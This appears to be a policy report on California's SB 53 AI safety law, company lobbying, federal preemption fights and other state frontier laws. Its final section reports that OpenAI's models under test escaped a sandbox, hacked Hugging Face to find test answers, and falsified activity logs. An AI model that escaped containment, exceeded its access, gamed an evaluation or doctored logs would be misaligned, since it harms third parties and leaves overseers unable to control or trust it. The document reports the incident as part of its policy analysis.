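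His comparison with the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build, was even weaker. That 1970 law requires officials to review building projects one at a time, whereas no official reviews or approves models under SB 53.

The most detailed reply, *The Safe Harbor Trap* by the pseudonymous writer nomadsvagabonds, distinguished harmonisation from substitution. When governments harmonise their rules, they agree on definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Lehane was asking for substitution, in which complying with one set of rules exempts a company from the other. The writer agreed that a strong federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but pointed out that no such federal law existed. CAISI's agreements were voluntary, dealt mainly with national security and did not require public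 results.

Lehane also argued that federal testers could use secret information and expertise that a state lacks. But SB 53 does not require the state to test anything. As nomadsvagabonds replied, California can make a company publish its safety plan without testing models for biological weapons.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote on X that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", as Transformer reported. Outsiders can't know OpenAI's motives, but he was right that the letter asked California to defer to federal rules that the company had not described.

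Lehane's letter was still softer than OpenAI's 2024 response, when Jason Kwon opposed SB 1047 and wanted the federal government to handle frontier safety. Lehane accepted that California might adopt its own requirements. He also offered a European code as a substitute, even though it places duties on developers regardless of how their customers use a model. OpenAI objected to overlapping regulation by different governments, but it did not object in principle to rules on model developers.

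California granted a small part of the request. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the federal rule must be at least as strict. This is harmonisation in the sense nomadsvagabonds meant, because a developer can't qualify just by signing something.

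After Newsom signed the law on 29 September, OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (NBC News, *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*). Radice was probably referring to the clause that might one day let federal rules replace some of California's. The statement did not mention safety frameworks or whistleblowers.

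### Meta's qualified approval

Meta began to speak favourably of SB 53 before it was signed. Its spokesperson Jim Cullinan commented for TechCrunch's interview with Wiener, published on 23 September (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). According to a summary in All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*, Cullinan said Meta supported regulation that balanced safety with innovation and that SB 53 was a step in that direction, though it could be improved. After the signing, another spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, called the law "a positive step" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

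SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that Meta disliked most. It lets each developer choose its own safety tests, and it has no shutdown requirement or duty of care over what other people do with published weights. These changes may explain Meta's response to SB 53, but neither spokesperson gave them as reasons.

Meta remained wary of state regulation even though it supported SB 53. It launched a super PAC, a political fund, to influence AI legislation in California. At the launch, its vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, said that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation". He was talking about California in general, not SB 53. He probably made the remark before Meta supported the bill, because The Verge put the launch in August and Transformer had written about the fund by early September. NBC News instead dated the remark to a few days before the signing, which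 would mean that Meta had turned against state rules after supporting the bill.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

None of these three companies registered a position on SB 53, and none seems to have commented on it publicly before Newsom signed it. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab lists Google with Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that warned against state AI laws of any sort. That suggests Google did not welcome SB 53, but it doesn't show that the company tried to stop it.

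Neither Musk nor xAI is known to have said that they accepted SB 53, which imposed duties on xAI. Musk had personally supported SB 1047 because he thought governments should regulate dangerous technology. That reason would also apply to SB 53, but it is not enough to count him or xAI as supporters.

At a hearing on 11 September, Diane Dixon, vice chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position on SB 53. He answered, "I can't speak for them", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Dixon reminded him that he had met with them. A representative of Anthropic spoke in favour of the bill, and four trade associations spoke against it. The committee approved it by 12 votes to 1.

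### Andreessen Horowitz kept its main objection

After the signing, Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that the law had "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But he thought it went wrong "by regulating how the technology is developed", which he thought would squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies.

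McCune's complaint about startups is hard to reconcile with his praise, since SB 53 imposes no duties on most startups. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, told Nolan that worries about startups were "overblown", since a tiny company cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power.

McCune's argument about other states was stronger. He warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to follow. SB 53 alone would not create that patchwork, but other states could copy it with lower thresholds. TechCrunch's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reported that the firm's chief legal officer and its head of AI policy also claimed that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, risked breaching constitutional limits on how far states may regulate interstate commerce. Ramaswamy had said much the same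 about SB 1047.

SB 53 has no perjury clause, shutdown duty or new standard of care, all of which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked in the summer of 2024, and it treats small companies lightly. The firm still disapproved, because the law regulates developers instead of people who misuse AI, and because a state passed it.

Y Combinator, the National Venture Capital Association, Engine and NetChoice all wrote against SB 1047 in 2024, but none is listed among the registered opponents of SB 53. Dean Ball, another prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle most Americans' worries about AI but could still be "worth doing".

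### The trade associations changed one argument

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They kept that position in September, although they thanked Wiener for his changes. After the bill passed, CCIA asked Newsom to veto it, and so did the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed it throughout. Lima-Strong pointed out that groups like these have some of the large AI companies as members.

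In their 2024 letters, the three associations had complained that SB 1047 regulated AI technology instead of high-risk applications. In their joint letter in September, they asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models" and objected that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. Their request would make the law cover more model developers and put more duties on startups, the opposite of what McCune wanted.

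The associations may have wanted an argument that would worry legislators more than they wanted a broader law. A bill that covered small developers would have lost the exemption for startups, one of Wiener's best answers to his critics. But the associations had already made the argument in 2024, when they warned that small models could be dangerous.

The associations' other complaints had changed little. They still wanted the law to say that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unrelated company substantially modifies it. They also thought California's existing whistleblower law was sufficient.

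Some of their criticism overstated the bill's demands. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessarily frequent, but a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. They also warned of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but that is the maximum, and the law ties the amount to how serious the violation is.

### Did OpenAI, Meta and Google oppose SB 53?

Published accounts disagree about which developers supported SB 53. GovTech called Meta and OpenAI two of the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reported soft support from both companies. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that other developers "got behind" the bill, but cited only a statement Meta made after the signing.

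In order of date, the evidence is as follows:

- July 2025: the three trade associations oppose the bill unless legislators amend it. TechNet's members in 2024 had included OpenAI, Google and Meta.
- 11 August: Lehane asks for an exemption, without naming SB 53.
- August: Meta launches its super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, back another, Leading the Future.
- Early September: Transformer reports that the industry is making its complaints mostly in Wiener's office and not in public. They concern paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.
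- 9 September: the Senate's floor analysis lists eight opponents, all of them associations and none an AI developer.
- 11 September: Dixon asks why the large platforms have taken no position.
- 23 September: Meta's spokesperson calls SB 53 a step in the right direction.
- 29 September: Newsom signs the bill, and OpenAI and Meta welcome it.
- August 2026: OpenAI refers to its "public support" for the law, in the words of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, who adds that it lobbied against the bill in 2025.

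The word "vocal" is therefore wrong. A company that publicly opposes a California bill usually registers its opposition or writes a letter against the bill, as OpenAI did in 2024. None of the three companies is known to have done either with SB 53, and Dixon would probably not have asked her question if they had.

Some companies probably opposed the bill privately, but this is harder to prove. The Verge reported that most AI companies initially opposed it, publicly or privately, and Nolan wrote that several had lobbied against it. Apart from Lehane's letter, neither linked a specific demand to a specific company.

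The trade associations' opposition is weak evidence of any one member's position. TechNet opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, while Anthropic, a TechNet member in 2024, endorsed the bill. A company that pays for an association's lobbying shares some responsibility for that lobbying, but may still disagree with the association on a given bill.

OpenAI did not publicly oppose SB 53 by name, but it did not support it in 2025 either. It asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the law's force, then praised the result once it was law. When OpenAI later spoke of its public support, it was describing its position after the signing. Meta gave the bill lukewarm approval before it became law, while funding a campaign against state regulation in general. The claim that Google opposed the bill rests on the positions of its trade associations and its general dislike of state AI laws.

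### Positions on both bills

The dates in the table are those of the statements, where an actor made one.

| Actor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | What became of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, 23 July; benefits probably outweigh costs, 21 August | Endorsed, 8 September | Largely met: before harm, the state enforces disclosure and the developer's own plan |
| OpenAI | Opposed, 21 August | Asked for an exemption, 11 August; welcomed the law, 29 September | Stayed: still preferred federal rules, but no longer asked the state to keep out |
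| Meta | Opposed, June to August | Mild approval, 23 and 29 September | Largely met on safety tests and published weights; its dislike of state regulation stayed |
| Google | Sent a critical letter, summer | No known statement | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral; preferred a national law | No known statement | Unknown |
| xAI | Musk said California "should probably pass" it, 26 August; no company letter known | No known statement from Musk or the company | None known |
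| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, 2 August | Objected, but praised the provisions for startups, late September | Stayed: regulate misuse, not development |
| Y Combinator | Opposed, June | No registered position | The warning about jail no longer applied |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended, July to September | Changed from "regulate uses" to "cover every risky model"; complaints about penalties and modified models stayed |
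| CCIA | Opposed | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto | The same as the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed; asked for a veto | Opposed; asked for a veto | Stayed opposed; endorsed the other associations' comments at the September hearing |

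## Did the companies want federal law to override the states?

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI and several other opponents of SB 1047 wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, without imposing binding federal rules on developers instead. A year later, OpenAI was asking for such rules. Anthropic had wanted them all along, but in 2026 it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden more state law than the company was later willing to defend.

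### What preemption does

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law takes priority over state law, and overriding state law in this way is called preemption. It happens when Congress expressly forbids states to regulate a subject, or when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot preempt state laws just by signing an order. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its 2025 proposals to the White House, quoted in National Law Review, which said that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

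The effect on safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state law. Take a developer that skips a test it promised in its SB 53 framework, for which California can seek a penalty. Congress could change that in several ways:

- If it only forbids states to regulate AI developers, no government can penalise the company for breaking its promise.
- If it forbids state rules but requires the test itself, a federal agency can act and California cannot. The federal rule is then a ceiling, because no state may ask for more.
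- If it requires the test and leaves state laws alone, both governments can act, and California can demand a better test. The federal rule is then a floor.

A company that says it wants federal regulation could mean any of these.

### The moratorium of 2025

OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws, less than seven months after telling Wiener that frontier models were a federal responsibility. In return, it suggested a voluntary framework that, as Fortune (2025) reported, would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government without setting rules. Google also asked the administration that month to preempt state rules on frontier AI.

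In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The bill placed no new safety duties on developers. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to keep the ban, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it too. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly disagreed.

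The ban would have covered laws on the uses of AI as well as laws on developers. A year earlier, trade associations had told California to regulate high-risk applications instead of models. Under the ban, a state that followed this advice and passed a law on AI in hiring could not have enforced that law. The ban was easier to reconcile with the investors' view that existing criminal law was enough, because it would have left general laws, such as those against fraud, in place.

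Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too fast for such a long ban, which could leave no regulator in charge. He asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard. He pointed out that no federal statute required the disclosures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were making voluntarily.

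Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that Amodei had misdescribed the choice. According to Reason, he thought the real choice was between a federal rule limited to transparency and "intrusive state regimes" with audits, liability and even criminal penalties. He was right that many state proposals went beyond transparency. But the moratorium contained no federal transparency rule, so it would have removed the state laws without replacing them.

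On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out the moratorium. Eight days later, Wiener announced that SB 53 would become a transparency bill. If the moratorium had passed, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. According to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, such attempts were difficult because a bill outside the budget process needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans therefore needed seven Democrats, who had little reason to support a bill that only removed state laws.

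On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately resisted the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state laws.

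The order did not repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 is known to have followed. Musk's xAI sued California that December over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Also in December, Andreessen Horowitz published a plan for a federal law. The federal government would regulate the development of models, and states could still punish harmful uses within their borders. This matched what the firm had told Wiener in 2024, but the plan also included a national transparency standard, under which developers would publish basic facts about a model, such as who built it and what it was for. The standard would require much less than SB 53, with no published plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the firm had accepted that a federal law could place some duty on developers.

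### Political spending

Companies and investors also spent heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group raised about $125 million in 2025, and its advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for uniform national AI rules.

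Its first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly who was running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, New York's bill on frontier developers. The group attacked him in November 2025, and the governor signed the bill a month later.

Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not establish OpenAI's position. But they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later public praise of New York for passing the law that Bores wrote.

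Meta ran its own political committees and planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. One committee worked only in California, and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, supported candidates in other states. State legislators cannot pass federal law, so this spending is better evidence that Meta wanted fewer state rules than that it wanted a federal rule.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption without strong rules in exchange. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had funded opposition to Leading the Future and spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting the worst attempts at preemption. 凤凰网 published a full Chinese translation of his post as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

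Leading the Future raised more than six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic gave to Public First Action. New York and Illinois still passed laws on frontier developers, and by the end of 2026 Congress had not preempted either law.

### The case against fifty sets of rules

The companies had a serious argument for uniform rules. Developers don't train a separate frontier model for each state, so a test that one state requires before release applies to the model everyone uses. If two states require different tests, the developer has to run both. The strictest state legislature can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote for its members.

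More rules do not necessarily make a model safer. If ten states each required an outside assessment every four months, and each insisted on its own assessor and form, a developer would undergo 30 assessments a year. If the assessors all asked about the same dangers, most of the work would be wasted, and the engineers who answered their questions would have less time to fix problems.

The public may not benefit from the extra documents either. Reason quoted the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt, who supported a national transparency law but thought 50 state versions could "actually make models less legible". If a developer reports the same incident under ten different definitions, outsiders may struggle to tell how many incidents there were.

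This worry looked urgent because more than 781 AI bills were pending in the states in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). OpenAI also argued that legal costs fall hardest on startups because they have fewer people to deal with them.

Most pending bills never become law, and many of the state AI bills concerned particular uses of AI. Fortune's example of overlap was a pair of bills on discrimination in Texas and California. A company can adapt more easily when states differ in their rules on uses, for instance by withdrawing a hiring tool from one state. The argument about a single national product is strongest against rules on model development, which few states had.

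California, New York and Illinois, the three states that had passed such laws by October 2026, had also copied one another. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer can use one framework to meet most of the requirements in all three states.

Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, defended the remaining differences between state laws. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argued that independent legislatures try out more ideas than one regulator would, and that Congress should set a floor that states can exceed. This is persuasive while nobody knows which rules work best, but less so for paperwork, since nobody learns anything from having ten different incident forms. A federal law could standardise the forms and deadlines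 without stopping a state from requiring better tests.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

With no federal law in sight, OpenAI sought uniform rules through the states. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt. He published this on 15 July 2026, after the lobbying had begun. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* described OpenAI's effort moving from California to New York and then Illinois.

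This was a large change from August 2025, when OpenAI had asked California for an exemption. Lehane now wanted every state law to require a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

He credited California with the disclosure rules and New York with showing that another state could adopt them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. It still goes further than SB 53, giving large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and the penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million. The duties start on 1 January 2027.

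Illinois made a bigger addition in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* identified the audits as the law's main difference from those in California and New York. California's legislators had taken audits out of SB 53. An auditor in Illinois could discover from a company's records that it had skipped a test it promised to run, while California's Attorney General may learn of this only from an employee.

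Lehane also warned against "policy creep" beyond the common elements. He argued that states should not manage major national security risks or run highly technical reviews, because federal experts have access to classified systems. Under his plan, states could still experiment with rules on young users, electricity and AI education. If every state followed this advice, OpenAI would have most of the benefits of a federal ceiling without an act of Congress.

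The merit of that bargain depends on how good the common standard is. Lehane accepted audits after Illinois required them, so his standard can become stricter. But a standard that relies on states passing matching laws gives each state a reason not to be the next to improve it.

A Massachusetts proposal would go beyond the common elements by making large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over it. OpenAI wanted each new state law to match the last one. Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic saw SB 53 as a start and used it to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role in the Illinois law, which he considered the strongest in the country.

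OpenAI did not oppose every addition. In September 2026 it supported several more California bills as part of the same strategy, as Forkast reported.

### The federal bills of 2026

The White House returned to preemption on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The proposals would have freed developers from some state duties without giving them a new federal regulator.

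Opinion in Washington shifted in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

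Their draft offered an exchange that earlier attempts had lacked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those duties included independent audits that would have gone well beyond the ones in Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override the frontier laws of all three states. Trahan's office said it would also have overridden the training-data law that xAI was fighting in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

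In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, judged that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its preemption was so broad that the bill as a whole was harmful as written. Both judgements can be right, because the federal duties might be stronger than SB 53's, while a ban on state laws about "AI development" could also remove state rules that the draft did not replace.

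Lehane welcomed the draft in July as "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. By then, OpenAI had its own federal blueprint, under which the federal government would lead the testing of the most advanced models through CAISI and companies would have to meet requirements on audits, incident reports, security and whistleblowers. Kwon's letter about SB 1047 had not described federal requirements of this kind, and OpenAI had left them out of its March 2025 proposals.

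The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption of state laws "far more fully" than the tests, thresholds and assessors the federal system would depend on. If Congress enacted both parts at once, the state rules could disappear the day the bill became law, while the federal tests might take years to develop. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were working.

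Anthropic set a stricter condition, asking Congress on 10 June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). On the same day, Amodei published an essay arguing that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory testing and wrote that the release of models that failed high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

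By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with some of the same powers. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SB 1047 also centred on a duty of care, so Congress was now discussing a national version of the rule companies had fought in California.

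The table compares the main proposals by what they would have removed and what they would have put in its place.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Federal duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposals, March 2025 | State AI laws in general | None; voluntary framework |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration chose to challenge | None |
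| Andreessen Horowitz's plan, December 2025 | Laws on model development | Publish basic facts about models |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Several, including independent audits |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care; government could block models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Outside evaluation; a court could block models |

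None of these had become law by early December 2026, and they faced obstacles from several sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, while Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Those subjects make up most of SB 53 and include the main addition in Illinois. The draft left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, and Anthropic said it also preserved those on whistleblowers and liability.

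In exchange, evaluators would check the largest developers' models. The evaluators had to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but developers could pay them, and they could certify their own qualifications. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. This problem is common when companies choose their own inspectors, and the draft did little to prevent it. Evaluators did not need a licence, so Commerce could not refuse one to a careless evaluator.

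To block a model, the government would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with harm on the same scale as SB 53 required. In the power grid example, Commerce would have had to prove that an attack on that scale was imminent. Commerce might know that the model could plan such an attack but not know of anyone who intended to use it for one, and a judge might then find no imminent risk.

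Supporters of stricter rules said the draft was worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's version might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

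Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend. He wrote that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and even then wanted it to be narrow. He said the draft was based on some of Anthropic's published ideas and didn't include everything it wanted. But he agreed to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

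Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, and he was plainly right about the evaluators. Illinois already required independent audits. Under Anthropic's own principle, Congress should override that law only with something better, and it is hard to call a system of self-certified evaluators better than independent audits.

Cimino also wrote that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. To win them over, Anthropic might have had to give up some state law in exchange for a federal power to block models, which no state law then provided. That power could have been valuable, but the draft made it so hard to use that critics saw little to gain from the exchange.

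Amodei defended going through the courts more fully in his December post. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models might approve them carelessly, while one that had to justify its decisions to a judge would be more rigorous. This may be true of routine decisions. Mowshowitz's objection concerns emergencies, when a mistake could be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. A law could allow this by requiring a court hearing within days of the order.

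Amodei also took responsibility for the draft. He admitted that it should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption was too broad, and he wrote that he had not read it. That makes the draft weaker evidence of a deliberate change in Anthropic's policy, though the company's staff had given it to members of Congress as something Anthropic could support.

Anthropic has since moved away from it. On 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported the next day that the principles had a cool reception outside Anthropic. In a post on 7 December, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states, not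 a maximum. Under such a law, Massachusetts could still require an evaluation every four months.

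## Did SB 53 work when AI models hacked outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The public found out because the victim, and then OpenAI, chose to disclose it. It is harder to judge how well the rest of the law has worked, because most of what developers send the state is secret and nobody routinely checks what they publish.

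### The law's first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks on their own websites. They don't have to file the frameworks with the state, and the law creates no official list of developers that have one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all adopted frameworks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) call these frameworks an industry best practice but say that some developers reported too little. For companies that already had a framework, the main change was that the Attorney General could now penalise them for not following it.

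At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She complained that legislators couldn't tell, but didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this problem. Its 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

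The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the weaker framework and explains the change.

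Nobody outside government can count the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that omits companies' names. The Attorney General is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in its first year.

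*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks what they say. This overstates the government's role, because SB 53 doesn't let officials inspect a developer or send in an auditor. But the report also concludes that California needs better ways to assess models and has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It is meant to guide California's choices in putting the law into practice, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be.

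The report's contributors know the subject well, and several have since moved to organisations with a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI.

### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that other people publish. On 16 July it announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help.

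Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been using an isolated environment to test how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and, citing Bloomberg, put the number of models at three instead of two.

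By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in which they found that about 700 AI agents, meaning copies of models working on their own, had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

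OpenAI voluntarily gave these researchers access and limited what they could examine. They studied the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures.

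Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a separate attack in May in which its agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The table compares the facts with the four kinds of incident the law covers.

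| Reportable incident | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No known theft or alteration of such weights | Death or injury, and probably the access too |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | A cyberattack without human supervision, which is the right kind of conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
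| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified activity logs | Open to argument |

The first three clauses are poorly suited to hacking. Victims of a break-in usually lose confidential data and customers' trust and have to repair their systems, but people are rarely injured. None of the three clauses would have applied even if the models had broken into a power company's control room, as long as the company stopped them before they switched anything off.

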